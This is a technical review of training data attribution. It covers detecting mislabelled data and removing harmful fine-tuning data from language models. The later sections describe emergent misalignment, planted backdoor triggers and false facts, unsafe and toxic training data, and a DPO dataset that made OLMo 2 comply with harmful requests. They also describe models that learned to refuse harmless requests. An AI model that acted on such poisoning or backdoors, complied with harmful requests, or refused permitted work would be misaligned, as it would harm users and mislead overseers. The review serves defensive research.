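Diff-In is Tan and colleagues' own method. Like TracIn, it follows the training run, adding up the changes in an example's influence from one step to the next, but it also accounts for curvature. The influence function and EK-FAC use only the finished model, and on the two larger image datasets their scores were little or no better than chance. Following the run seems to matter more than the choice of formula, probably because the finished network has already fitted many of the mislabeled examples, which shrinks their gradients.

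That also makes loss a weak baseline here. Tan and colleagues did not compare the influence methods with confident learning or with loss recorded throughout training, either of which would have been a harder test.

Self-influence also found more of the wrong labels than validation influence in this experiment. With Diff-In, the top 20% of the CIFAR-100 list contained 91.4% of the wrong labels when ranked by self-influence and 84.3% when ranked by validation influence. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) reached a similar conclusion after comparing four scores computed with TracIn on three image and three tabular datasets. Self-influence was the best at finding randomly flipped labels, and the plain sum of an example's influence over a validation set was the worst because positive and negative effects cancel out.

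*Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) explains where much of this noise comes from. When two correctly labelled examples belong to different classes, their gradients are almost perpendicular, so the influence of one on the other is usually close to zero and about equally likely to be positive or negative. A mislabelled example does clear harm mainly to examples of its true class. The paper's method therefore averages an example's influence over each class separately and keeps the most negative average.

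On text datasets with randomly flipped labels, using a class-based score improved most influence methods without extra computation. It did not help when the score ignored gradient size, since wrong labels tend to produce large gradients. In Myrtakis and colleagues' comparison, however, the class-based score did not beat self-influence.

Wrong labels are harder to find when there are fewer of them. Myrtakis and colleagues found that self-influence was effective when more than 10% of labels were wrong, but less effective at lower rates and when only one class contained errors. Many experiments plant errors in 10% or 20% of a dataset, but carefully prepared datasets often have far fewer.

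### Mistakes with a pattern

A random flip among CIFAR-100's 100 classes might relabel a maple tree as a bus, which thousands of other images contradict. A person is more likely to call the maple an oak, and other people will make the same mistake. As with a biased annotator, the wrong labels then support one another, so a method built on leave-one-out effects can miss them because removing one leaves the others in place. Held-out predictions have the same problem, because the model making them has learned the mistake from the other examples.

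The largest comparison of detection methods suggests that results on randomly flipped labels don't hold for errors made by labeling rules. In *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) tested ten methods, including self-influence, TracIn, confident learning and loss. They used 19 text and tabular datasets and trained about 3 million models. In one version of each dataset, they gave 30% of the examples a randomly chosen label. In the other, the labels came from imperfect rules, such as one that might mark every comment containing a link as spam. Between 3% and 50% of these labels were wrong, depending on the dataset.

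George and colleagues judged each method by the test loss of a model retrained after the repair. No method was a clear winner, and the methods' ranges of results across datasets overlapped heavily. AGRA, the most consistent, checks whether an example's gradient points the same way as the average gradient of a batch of other examples, which makes it a close relative of influence scoring. A method's success on random flips did not clearly correlate with its success on the rule-made errors.

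For tabular data and text, influence performs about as well as the checks that need less compute. Confident learning is a reasonable place to start, since it works with any classifier that produces probabilities and needs only a few extra training runs.

Ye and colleagues tested influence methods on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, versions of the CIFAR datasets whose labels include real mistakes by human annotators. They used AUC to measure how well each method ranked wrong labels above correct ones, with 0.5 being chance. They also had each method suggest new labels. The CIFAR-10N columns use that dataset's "worst" set of labels.

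| Method | CIFAR-10N: AUC | CIFAR-100N: AUC | CIFAR-10N: correct suggestions (%) | CIFAR-100N: correct suggestions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | 0.658 | 0.575 | 19.3 | 0.3 |
| TracIn | 0.657 | 0.561 | 50.7 | 20.1 |
| GEX | 0.933 | 0.902 | 80.4 | 22.4 |
| FVM | 0.965 | 0.908 | 86.1 | 70.6 |

TracIn had found most of the randomly flipped labels in CIFAR-100, but it was barely better than chance at finding the human mistakes here. The two studies also differ in other ways, so the type of error may not fully explain the weaker result. Ye and colleagues attribute it to the sharp curvature of the validation loss. When they ran LiSSA at the checkpoint where it worked best, its AUC rose to 0.790 on CIFAR-10N but fell slightly on CIFAR-100N.

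FVM, their own method, first tunes the trained network on a trusted validation set to find parameters around which the validation loss is flat, then computes the scores at those parameters. GEX found the errors nearly as well but required 32 rounds of tuning, and its suggested labels for CIFAR-100N were much worse. Even FVM's suggestions for that dataset were wrong about three times in ten, so someone should review them before changing any labels.

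This comparison included only influence methods. A network tuned on trusted labels can also predict each image's class directly, and images where the prediction differs from the label can be flagged. Without a comparison against that check, it isn't clear how much of FVM's success comes from the influence formula and how much from the trusted data.

### What happens to accuracy

Tan and colleagues' figures let us separate the benefit of deleting wrong labels from the benefit of correcting them. The first two columns of numbers come from networks trained with 20% of the labels flipped and then retrained without the flipped examples. The last column comes from a separate experiment in the same paper that used the original data, with no labels flipped. Perfect correction would restore this data.

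| Dataset | 20% of labels flipped (%) | Flipped examples deleted (%) | Original labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 70.7 | 74.1 | 78.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 39.7 | 45.7 | 49.3 |
| ImageNet | 61.3 | 72.9 | 76.4 |

The two experiments appear comparable, because training on a random 80% of the original data in the second gave exactly the same accuracies as deleting the flipped 20% in the first. Deleting the flipped examples raised accuracy by 3.4 to 11.6 points. Correcting their labels would have added about another 4 points, because it keeps the images. On GSM8K, deleting the altered answers raised accuracy from 81.7% to 92.3%.

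These gains are upper limits because the researchers knew which labels they had flipped, and a real checker would miss some. On ImageNet, even the best ranking put only about half of the wrong labels in the top 20%.

There is less evidence on naturally occurring label errors, and the gains are smaller. Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to remove suspicious images from ImageNet before training a ResNet, and described the improvement as moderate. Wu and colleagues saw only small gains with CHEF, but they had corrected less than 1% of the labels in each dataset.

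George and colleagues retrained models on the rule-labelled datasets after relabelling examples and after deleting them. Giving the 10% least trusted examples their true labels led to lower test loss on most datasets than doing the same for a random 10%. Deleting exactly the mislabelled examples consistently beat training on everything, even though it left less data. When real detection methods chose the examples, deletion usually helped, but only with a clean validation set for choosing how many to delete and for tuning the models.

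Deletion gave no improvement when the validation set contained the same kinds of errors as the training data. Tuning usually led to no deletions, because learning the errors improved the score on that validation set. George and colleagues ask whether clean examples should be used for validation when a developer could train on them directly.

To make the comparison fair, they also tuned the strength of regularisation separately for the original and the filtered data. Stronger regularisation discourages a model from fitting individual examples too closely, which makes it less sensitive to wrong labels. Models trained on the filtered data usually needed less of it. A comparison with fixed settings could exaggerate the benefit of cleaning, because tuning alone may provide some of that benefit.

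George and colleagues found only a mild correlation between how well a method separated wrong labels from correct ones and how well the retrained model performed. They suspect that performance also depends on which correct examples a method removes.

### Wrong labels in the test set

The measured gain can also be misleading because test sets contain errors too. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used datasets. They showed each flagged example to five people online and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. These are the results for seven of the datasets.

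| Test set | Examples flagged | Confirmed wrong | Confirmed share of flagged (%) | Share of test set wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 15 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 20 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 26 | 5.85 |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54 | 5.83 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55 | 2.90 |
| 20news (online posts) | 93 | 82 | 88 | 1.09 |
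| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 | 90 | 1.35 |

The average error rate across all ten was at least 3.3%. The true rate is probably higher, because nobody checked the examples the method did not flag, including any where the model agreed with a wrong label.

Random label errors in a test set make a repair look slightly less effective than it is. Suppose the test set has two classes and 5% of its labels are wrong at random. A model that is right 90% of the time will match 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86% of the labels. If a repair raises its true accuracy to 95%, it will match 90.5%, so a gain of 5 points appears as 4.5.

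When training and test labels share patterned errors, correcting the training labels can lower measured accuracy. Suppose both sets of labels come from annotators who label foxes as dogs, and 5% of the test images are such foxes. A model trained on the original labels classifies these foxes as dogs, which is scored as correct. After the training labels are corrected, the model classifies them as foxes, which is scored as wrong every time. Its measured accuracy falls by 5 points even though its true accuracy rises by 5.

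Northcutt and colleagues also found that, on images with wrong labels, larger networks were more likely than smaller ones to reproduce the wrong label and less likely to give the corrected one. Errors in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 were too rare to change the overall ranking of models. But on ImageNet with corrected labels, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by 6%.

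A practical solution is to have people check the test labels before measuring any repair, then compare the old and new models on the same corrected set. Checking test labels takes much less work than cleaning the training data because test sets are usually smaller. Northcutt and colleagues published corrected versions of the test sets they studied, but these aren't perfect. The team found cases in which all five reviewers agreed on a wrong correction.

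### Rare but correct examples

Many of the suspicious labels in the table of test sets turned out to be right. Reviewers kept the original label for 85 of the 100 flagged MNIST digits and 221 of the 275 flagged CIFAR-10 images. Deleting everything on those two lists would have removed about four or five good examples for every bad one. The correctly labeled images included a photograph from inside a cockpit, labeled "airplane", and a close-up of part of an old sewing machine.

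Self-influence has the same problem. When George and colleagues used TracIn to rank CIFAR-10 images, the most suspicious ones included a dog that looked like a cat and a close-up of the front of a truck. In a dataset of animal photographs, the most suspicious images included a coyote sitting in a bus and drawings of a cheetah and a wolf.

Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as a wrong label. If 99 of every 100 patients with a certain set of test results are healthy, any of these methods would flag the record of the one who is ill as an error. George and colleagues treat a label as wrong if its true probability falls below a chosen threshold. They accept that this definition doesn't suit models meant to recognise unusual cases.

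Deleting such examples can do harm. George and colleagues cite earlier research showing that rare examples provide the last few percentage points of accuracy in the best classifiers and carry most of the information about small groups. In their own benchmark, most methods deleted a larger share of the smaller classes, which left the dataset less balanced. Deleting the same proportion from each class avoids this, but it made no consistent difference to the test loss. They did not report accuracy separately for the small classes, where harm would be most likely to appear.

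The timing of the measurement also affects how much self-influence confuses rare examples with errors. Myrtakis and colleagues made one class rare in each of three tabular datasets. Scores summed over all of training singled out the rare examples in the dataset with two classes, but not in the two datasets with more classes. In one of those two, scores from the first pass over the data singled out every rare example. A developer who uses early scores because the network has not yet memorised its labels may therefore find more rare examples mixed in with the errors.

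Adding altered copies of the training examples, such as cropped or mirrored photographs, and scoring the data again can help separate rare but correct examples from ambiguous ones. The rare examples should become easier for the model to learn, while the ambiguous ones should stay difficult. Validation influence can also help if the trusted set contains similar rare cases. The simplest protection is to have a person correct labels instead of deleting examples automatically, because a reviewer who sees a coyote in a bus can leave the label as it is.

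## Can removing flagged examples undo harm from known bad data in a language model?

Researchers can plant harmful answers in an ordinary fine-tuning dataset, much as they flip labels in a classifier's training data. They then train a language model on the dataset and check whether the scores identify the planted answers. Because they know which examples are bad, they can calculate precision (the share of flagged examples that they planted) and recall (the share of planted examples that the method flagged) without anyone reading the data. They can also train a model without the planted answers for comparison.

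Those same advantages limit what the test shows. Planted examples usually come from a different source than the rest of the data, so a method may find them by their topic or style without estimating their effect on training. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* warns that fine-tuning datasets often contain examples that weaken a model's safety without looking harmful, and a test that plants openly harmful answers doesn't cover these. Some of these experiments also don't test whether retraining without the flagged examples improves the model.

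### Emergent misalignment

Much of this research studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad answers about one narrow subject makes a model misbehave on many others. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, and fine-tuning on bad career advice had the same effect in Paulo and colleagues' experiments. In *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a model fine-tuned on misaligned opinions answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon.

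Attribution is hard here because the unwanted answer may share neither words nor a subject with the training examples that caused it. Paulo and colleagues also found that the most harmful examples vary from model to model, so a list of examples to delete for one model may not work for another.

Removing answers that look bad doesn't always help. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model guides its training on them. The misalignment came from the teacher. Before each update, an LLM judge removed the student's misaligned or incoherent answers, about 15% to 20% of the total. A Llama student still gave misaligned answers 39.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% without the filter, and the filter changed the results for two other models by less than a percentage point. The paper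 concludes that the teacher was shifting the student's behaviour broadly, not just reinforcing a few bad answers.

### Replacing the test answer with a direction

An ordinary influence function needs a target answer, and the gradient of that answer reflects everything in it. The reply about revenge, for example, also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Kowal and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits a model's activations into features that people can often interpret) to group the training data by topic. Ordinary influence functions gave the highest scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food.

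Concept Influence uses a behaviour as the target instead. It starts from a direction v in the activations at one layer, such as a probe for "evil" answers. For a test text x with activations a(x), the strength of the behaviour is f(x) = v · a(x). The method then estimates how a training example z affected that number:

Concept Influence of z = −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This is the influence function with the gradient of f in place of the gradient of the test loss. Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign, but when it is included, a positive score means that training on z strengthens the behaviour. For the same question about revenge, groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime had the highest scores.

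The new target doesn't make the calculation faster. Scoring 1,000 examples with it took 1,170 seconds, compared with 1,161 for an ordinary influence function, and neither figure includes the time needed to invert the Hessian. Kowal and colleagues simplify the formula step by step to derive methods that need less compute.

1. Ignore curvature, so that H⁻¹ disappears and the score is a product of two gradients.
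2. Write both gradients in terms of the activations at the chosen layer. If J records how the activations respond to each parameter, the score becomes −vᵀ J(x) J(z)ᵀ ∇ₐL(z), where ∇ₐL(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations.
3. Drop J(x) J(z)ᵀ, which describes how an update on z moves the activations on x. This leaves −v · ∇ₐL(z), and the test text no longer matters.
4. Replace −∇ₐL(z) with the difference between the activations on the training answer and those on the model's own answer to the same prompt. The result is called projection difference: v · [a(training answer) − a(own answer)].
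5. Drop the model's own answer as well, leaving v · a(training answer). Kowal and colleagues call this the vector filter. Apart from scale, it is the activation score described earlier.

Suppose a training answer lies at 3.0 along the "evil" direction, and the model's own answer to that prompt lies at 2.8. The vector filter gives the example a high score of 3.0. Projection difference gives it only 0.2, because training on the answer would teach the model little that it doesn't already do. Projection difference is slower because the model has to write its own answer to every training prompt. It took 142 seconds for the 1,000 examples, compared with 57 for the vector filter.

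The derivation connects activation scores to training only loosely, because it doesn't limit the size of the error. The third step is especially drastic because it effectively assumes that an update on any example moves the activations on every text in the same way.

### Filtering and retraining Qwen2.5-7B

Kowal and colleagues tested the four methods on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and flawed solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was bad and half was ordinary. After fine-tuning the model, they had an LLM judge rate how "evil" its answers were from 0 to 100. They then deleted examples from the top or bottom of each method's ranking and retrained the model.

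Deleting the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the evil score in almost every case, while deleting the lowest-scoring ones tended to raise it. These opposite effects suggest that the changes weren't due only to having less training data. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Results were broadly similar for sycophancy and for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

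The researchers also trained models on only the top 10% to 20% of the ranking. With insecure code, the evil score rose from about 1 for the full dataset to about 10 for the selected part, according to Kowal and colleagues' summary for FAR.AI, a research organisation. They take this as a sign that a small share of the data can cause most of the harm. But half of the full dataset was ordinary code, and a good ranking leaves most of that out, so some of the increase could come from the higher proportion of bad code, even if every bad example were equally harmful. The career-advice experiment avoids this problem because all of its data was bad, and there the difference between the top and bottom of the ranking was clear but smaller.

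The performance of the lower-compute methods depended on how closely the training data resembled the behaviour. For opinions and medical advice, they beat ordinary influence functions. For the mathematics mistakes, the vector filter sometimes completely failed to identify the harmful examples. A wrong solution to an arithmetic problem would not seem evil to a reader, and its activations probably don't lie far along the "evil" direction either. Projection difference also became less reliable than influence functions when the subjects were far apart, although it sometimes worked where the vector filter failed.

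Kowal and colleagues recommend gradient-based methods when the training data and the behaviour are far apart, and activation-based methods when they are close. Researchers can easily follow this advice when they planted the fault themselves, but a developer who doesn't yet know what caused a behaviour can't tell which situation applies. A vector filter finding nothing is therefore weak evidence that the data is harmless.

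### Keeping 5% of a real dataset

The same researchers also tried the methods on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. About 2% to 3% of it is toxic, and nobody planted the toxic examples. They fine-tuned the older Qwen2-7B on the English part because the newer version already followed instructions so well that any improvement would have been hard to see.

Training on the full dataset raised the model's score on MTBench, a test of following instructions over several turns, from 38 to 67, but it also raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter gave the best result. Training on only the 5% of conversations that it ranked safest also produced an MTBench score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8.

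Most of the conversations were evidently unnecessary for the capability test, MTBench, so the filter could be very strict. The safety gain is small in absolute terms, at 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. A random 5% of the conversations would also have contained far fewer toxic ones than the full set, so it is the natural comparison for judging how much the ranking contributed. A developer would want to test other skills before discarding 95% of a dataset, since MTBench may not measure what the discarded conversations taught.

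### Finding planted examples almost perfectly

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest detection scores. It comes from the same group that had found influence functions performing poorly on language models. Their method, representation gradient tracing (RepT), represents each example by two lists of numbers from one layer of the model. The first is the activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarise what the model has read. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the answer, which shows how those activations would have to change to produce that answer. RepT joins the two lists into one vector and ranks training examples by how closely their vectors match the direction of the unwanted output's vector.

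In the main test, the researchers mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 clean ones. Models fine-tuned on this mix gave harmful answers to at least 99% of harmful test prompts, compared with 0.5% to 11.4% for models fine-tuned on clean data. Other tests planted a hidden trigger or a false fact. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, with precision measured over the same number of top-ranked examples as the researchers had planted.

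| Planted fault | Bad examples | Precision by chance (%) | Best of six other methods (%) | RepT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 250 of 5,000 | 5 | 29.2 | 96.6 |
| A trigger, "TY", that changes the sentiment of the answer | 250 of 5,000 | 5 | 7.7 | 99.7 |
| "Na" as the symbol for silver | 100 of 1,000 | 10 | 52.7 | 96.9 |
| Korea in place of Canada | 100 of 1,000 | 10 | 45.3 | 91.7 |

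The six competitors included TracIn, LESS and LoGRA, but not EK-FAC. Li and colleagues blame much of the competitors' failure on answer length. Short answers tend to have larger gradients, so a method that multiplies gradients can rank examples by length more than by content. RepT was also fast, and it still worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, where 98.5% of its top 100 examples were harmful.

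The tracing method can also score individual words in a training example. In the silver test, the incorrect "Na" stood out in the training sentences behind a wrong answer, so an editor would know exactly what to correct.

These tests suit RepT unusually well. The harmful training prompts resemble the harmful test prompts, and every poisoned example begins with the same trigger as the prompts that activate it. Since RepT compares the model's state after reading each prompt, it could find many of these examples by similarity alone. The main experiments also test only detection and don't retrain the models on the remaining data. Deleting 97% of the planted answers would probably help a great deal, but the other 3% might preserve some of the behaviour.

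### When better detection gives a worse repair

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, measured both how well methods detected unsafe training data and how the model behaved after retraining. They mixed either 97 unsafe answers from one source or 65 from another into 41,573 ordinary conversations, so about 0.2% of the data was unsafe. They also added more than 100 safe replies to unsafe prompts, so a method couldn't succeed by flagging every dangerous topic.

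Their method, DABUF, scores examples by how closely their gradients match those of a target set. Using the model's own unsafe answers as the target worked poorly when the answers were long, because most of the words in a long harmful answer are harmless and their gradients drown out the rest. DABUF instead takes its targets from the training data:

1. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, screens the whole dataset and picks out fewer than 200 suspicious examples.
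2. People check these and keep the ones that really are unsafe.
3. The verified examples become the target, and the method ranks all the training data by its similarity to them.
4. The researchers delete the top of the ranking and retrain.

The checking in the second step is manageable, but it means DABUF needs a classifier that can recognise at least some of the bad data. For short answers that showed gender bias, the model's own outputs worked well enough as targets.

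On one of the two unsafe datasets, existing classifiers found the planted answers more accurately than DABUF did, but the model retrained on DABUF's selection was safer. Jiao and colleagues found that attribution had a similar advantage over WildGuard in the easier version of their DATE-LM test. As with the bad career advice, the answers a classifier recognises most easily may not be the ones that change the model most.

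The evidence for this is limited. Pan and colleagues tested safety with 30 held-out prompts for one dataset and 20 for the other, so one answer changes the result by 3 to 5 percentage points. A rewritten version of the paper, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, addresses the problem of harmless words more directly by reducing their effect on the representations of both the training examples and the targets.

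### Penalising toxic text instead of deleting it

In pretraining data, harmful text is scattered through otherwise useful documents. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) studied toxic language in a billion tokens of web text. Nobody had planted the toxic language, but existing classifiers can recognise much of it, so it was easy to measure.

They first tried the usual repair on Pythia-160M, a small open model. After training it, they used EK-FAC to score every training example for its influence on toxic output, deleted the highest-scoring examples and retrained from scratch. Deleting up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half lowered it by 33%, but the model became clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

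Coalson and colleagues then changed both the way they chose harmful text and what they did with it.

1. They average the gradients over many toxic outputs and subtract the average over harmless outputs. This reduces the effect of punctuation and common words, which appear in both.
2. They score each token separately and flag the top 1%.
3. They start with the documents that contain the most flagged tokens and the highest total scores, because isolated high scores are often irrelevant.
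4. They select the flagged tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to a limit of 2% of the data.
5. They train a model on the full text, but with a penalty for predicting the selected tokens:

loss = −(sum of log p over ordinary tokens) + λ × (sum of log p over selected tokens)

Here p is the probability the model gives each token. The first term is the usual training loss. The second term falls as the selected tokens become less likely, and λ, which the researchers set to 1, controls its strength.

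Each model completed every test prompt 25 times. The toxicity score for each prompt is that of the most toxic completion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and lower scores are better for both toxicity and perplexity.

| Method | Pythia-160M: toxicity | Pythia-160M: perplexity | Llama 3.2 1B: toxicity | Llama 3.2 1B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
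| Ordinary training | 0.557 | 25.8 | 0.584 | 17.8 |
| Deleting texts with banned words | 0.413 | 25.6 | 0.440 | 17.8 |
| Deleting texts a classifier calls toxic | 0.339 | 25.6 | 0.371 | 17.7 |
| DPO | 0.348 | 26.5 | 0.481 | 18.0 |
| IF-Guide | 0.101 | 26.8 | 0.127 | 23.0 |

Using a classifier to choose which texts to delete lowered the small model's toxicity by 39% without hurting perplexity. Deleting half of the data by influence score lowered toxicity less. The comparison favours the classifier somewhat, because it was also used to measure toxicity afterwards and the researchers replaced the deleted texts with clean ones. Even so, anyone who only wants to delete openly toxic text has little reason to compute influence scores.

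The penalty worked far better than any kind of deletion. It also reduced subtler toxicity, such as stereotyping, according to a separate classifier. The penalty trains the model away from toxic text, whereas deletion only stops the model from learning from the deleted text, so it can still learn the same behavior from whatever toxic text remains. The result resembles Luo and colleagues' finding that rewriting an answer can work where deleting or reweighting it doesn't. However, Coalson and colleagues also improved how they selected examples, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

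The method made the models less fluent, raising perplexity by 4% for the smallest model and 29% for Llama. Coalson and colleagues think the larger models were more affected because they had too little training data. When they instead applied the penalty while further training an existing model, toxicity fell by a factor of 3 to 5.7 and perplexity rose by no more than 6.5%.

A small model can also do the scoring for a larger one. Scoring a billion tokens on one graphics processor took 145 hours with the Llama model and 7.5 hours with Pythia-160M and some shortcuts. The choice of scoring model made little difference to the final toxicity. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, the most harmful examples depended on the model. Toxic wording is probably toxic for any model, but how bad career advice spreads to other subjects may depend on what a particular model has already learned.

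### A formula against human reviewers

The experiments so far deleted the highest-scoring examples. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (June 2026), Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr compared this with having people review the flagged examples first. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 SFT pairs, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests with helpful answers. None of the pairs was deliberately bad, but the model also learned to refuse harmless requests, and they wanted to repair this side effect.

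The researchers first fitted a linear formula that predicts how likely the model is to refuse a prompt from 75 interpretable features of its activations. For each training pair, they took a single training step and calculated how the formula's weights would shift. One pair taught the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog. It strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as intended, but also affected features for religious stereotypes and copyright questions.

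The numerical criterion flagged a helpful pair if it pushed the model towards refusal more than the median refusal pair did, and applied the opposite rule to refusal pairs. This removed 86 of the 200 pairs. For the human review, two of the researchers examined the refusal pairs with the strongest influence in the unexpected direction. They marked a pair for removal if none of the ten features it affected most was both relevant to the request and pushed in the right direction. This removed 34 of the 48 pairs reviewed.

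An LLM judge then assessed each model's replies to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The number of harmless requests each model refused can be calculated from the precision and recall in the paper.

| Fine-tuning data | Refusal pairs / helpful pairs | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 74 | 4 | 85.0 |
| All 200 pairs | 100 / 100 | 97 | 38 | 79.5 |
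| After numerical removal | 53 / 61 | 96 | 36 | 80.0 |
| After human review | 66 / 100 | 96 | 28 | 84.0 |

Human review prevented ten of the 38 mistaken refusals but led to one missed harmful request. Numerical removal barely changed anything, even though it deleted more than twice as many pairs. Habibi and colleagues also tested a larger set of 5,000 prompts, measuring the probability of a refusal instead of judging written replies. The reviewed dataset again gave the best result, and numerical removal scored almost the same as the full dataset.

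The review's choice of pairs may not explain all of the gain. The review only considered refusal pairs and left 66 refusals against 100 helpful answers, and a model trained on fewer refusals is likely to refuse less often whichever ones are removed. Numerical removal took pairs from both groups and left them nearly balanced. Deleting 34 refusal pairs at random would show how much of the gain came from the change in proportions. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such control, and each result comes from a single training run.

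## Has it fixed faults that nobody planted?

A developer who notices a fault in a finished model has no list of planted examples to check the scores against, so they can't calculate precision or recall. The cause may be a few hundred bad answers, a pattern spread thinly across the dataset, or a badly designed reward. The best test is to change the suspected data, retrain, and see whether the fault shrinks. Few groups have published such a test for a fault that arose by accident. Some companies have described how they traced a fault and what they changed, but without a retraining experiment to confirm the cause.

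### Preference data that weakened refusals

Goodfire's repair of OLMo 2 7B is the most complete case. The public release of OLMo 2 includes copies from before and after DPO. Both refused plain harmful requests, but when a request also included an instruction about form, such as a word limit, the later copy often complied where the earlier one refused. The researchers noticed this in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. They found that the effect was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

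To trace the change, they described it in the same terms as the training pairs, as a difference between the activations of two answers. Let a(y) be the average activations for an answer y at one layer of the earlier copy. Then

behaviour vector b = average of [a(later copy's answer) − a(earlier copy's answer)]

pair vector d = a(accepted answer) − a(rejected answer)

score of the pair = b · d / (|b| |d|)

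The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which ranges from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on their lengths. It is high when the accepted answer differs from the rejected one in the same way that the model's answers changed during DPO.

Suppose the activations were only two numbers, one that rises with compliance and one with length. If DPO made the answers much more compliant and slightly longer, b might be (4, 1). If a pair's accepted answer complies and its rejected answer refuses at the same length, d might be (3, 0), which gives a score of 0.97. A harmless pair whose accepted answer is only longer, with d = (0, 2), would score 0.24. Swapping the labels of the first pair changes d to (−3, 0) and the score to −0.97.

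The researchers had another language model write 8,000 harmful requests and added one to three instructions about form to each. To separate the fault from a general willingness to comply, they kept a request only if the earlier copy's answers were harmless with and without the added instructions, and the later copy's answers were harmful only with them. Only 150 requests passed, and b is the average over those.

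They then added b to the earlier copy's activations as it wrote, a technique called steering. The copy began to comply with harmful requests that included an instruction about form, but its answers to plain harmful requests hardly changed. This showed, before anyone had edited the data, that the vector captured the fault.

In each of the five highest-scoring training pairs, the accepted answer complied with a request for crude, mocking or sexual content and the rejected answer refused. The five lowest-scoring pairs had the opposite pattern, and some rewarded too much caution. In one, the accepted answer declined to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme.

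The way the dataset was built may explain the first group. Several language models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The highest-graded answer became the accepted one, and a random choice from the rest became the rejected one. If GPT-4o gave enough credit for following instructions, a harmful answer could get a higher grade than a refusal.

### Deleting, swapping and dropping sources

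For each repair, the researchers changed the data and repeated DPO from the earlier copy. They tested the results by generating 100 answers to each of 120 requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, none of which they had used to build the vector.

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Fall in harmful answers (%) | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63 | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
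| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78 | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests; slightly worse at school mathematics |
| Delete all pairs with an answer from any of four source models | 84 | No significant change in mathematics |

These are large effects, given that Rosser and Lee found that deletion barely changed most of the behaviours they targeted in Olmo 3.

Swapping probably worked better than deleting because it reverses what a pair teaches instead of removing it. Goodfire interprets the result as evidence that the labels were systematically wrong. The swap alone doesn't prove this, since training a model to prefer refusals would make it refuse more even if the original labels had been reasonable. Reading the pairs gives better evidence, and those at the top of the list do look mislabelled.

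To find the worst sources, the researchers calculated what share of each source model's accepted answers appeared in the 3,000 highest-scoring pairs, then dropped the four models with the largest shares. They did this with four rankings, and each gave a different set of models. The most effective set came from a variant that scored each pair by its highest similarity to any one of the 150 requests. The 84% is therefore probably the best of four results.

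Dropping sources also removes much more data than the first repair, which deleted 8% of the pairs. If the 20 models had contributed equally, dropping four would delete about 37%. The advantage of dropping sources is that a developer can exclude a bad one from the next dataset without scoring every pair again.

### The competing methods

Goodfire compared its activation scores with two other rankings. For the first, an LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, rated the toxicity of both answers in each pair, and the researchers ranked the pairs by the difference. For the second, they adapted LESS, the gradient method from the DATE-LM benchmark, to preference data, with a set of harmful answers to the same 150 requests as its target.

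Activation scores gave the largest reduction when the researchers deleted 30,000 pairs and when they swapped labels. But for the smallest deletion, the judge and the gradient method both did better. That matters to a developer who wants a person to check every flagged pair, because a person can only read the top of the list.

Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The $30 doesn't include building the vector. To do that, the researchers generated 100 answers to each of the 8,000 requests, with and without the added instructions, from both copies of the model, and GPT-5-mini rated all 3.2 million answers. The judge needed only about 756,000 ratings to rank the entire training set. The gradient method relied on the same 150 requests, so it needed that preparation too. For a single fault, the judge may have been the cheapest of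 the three overall.

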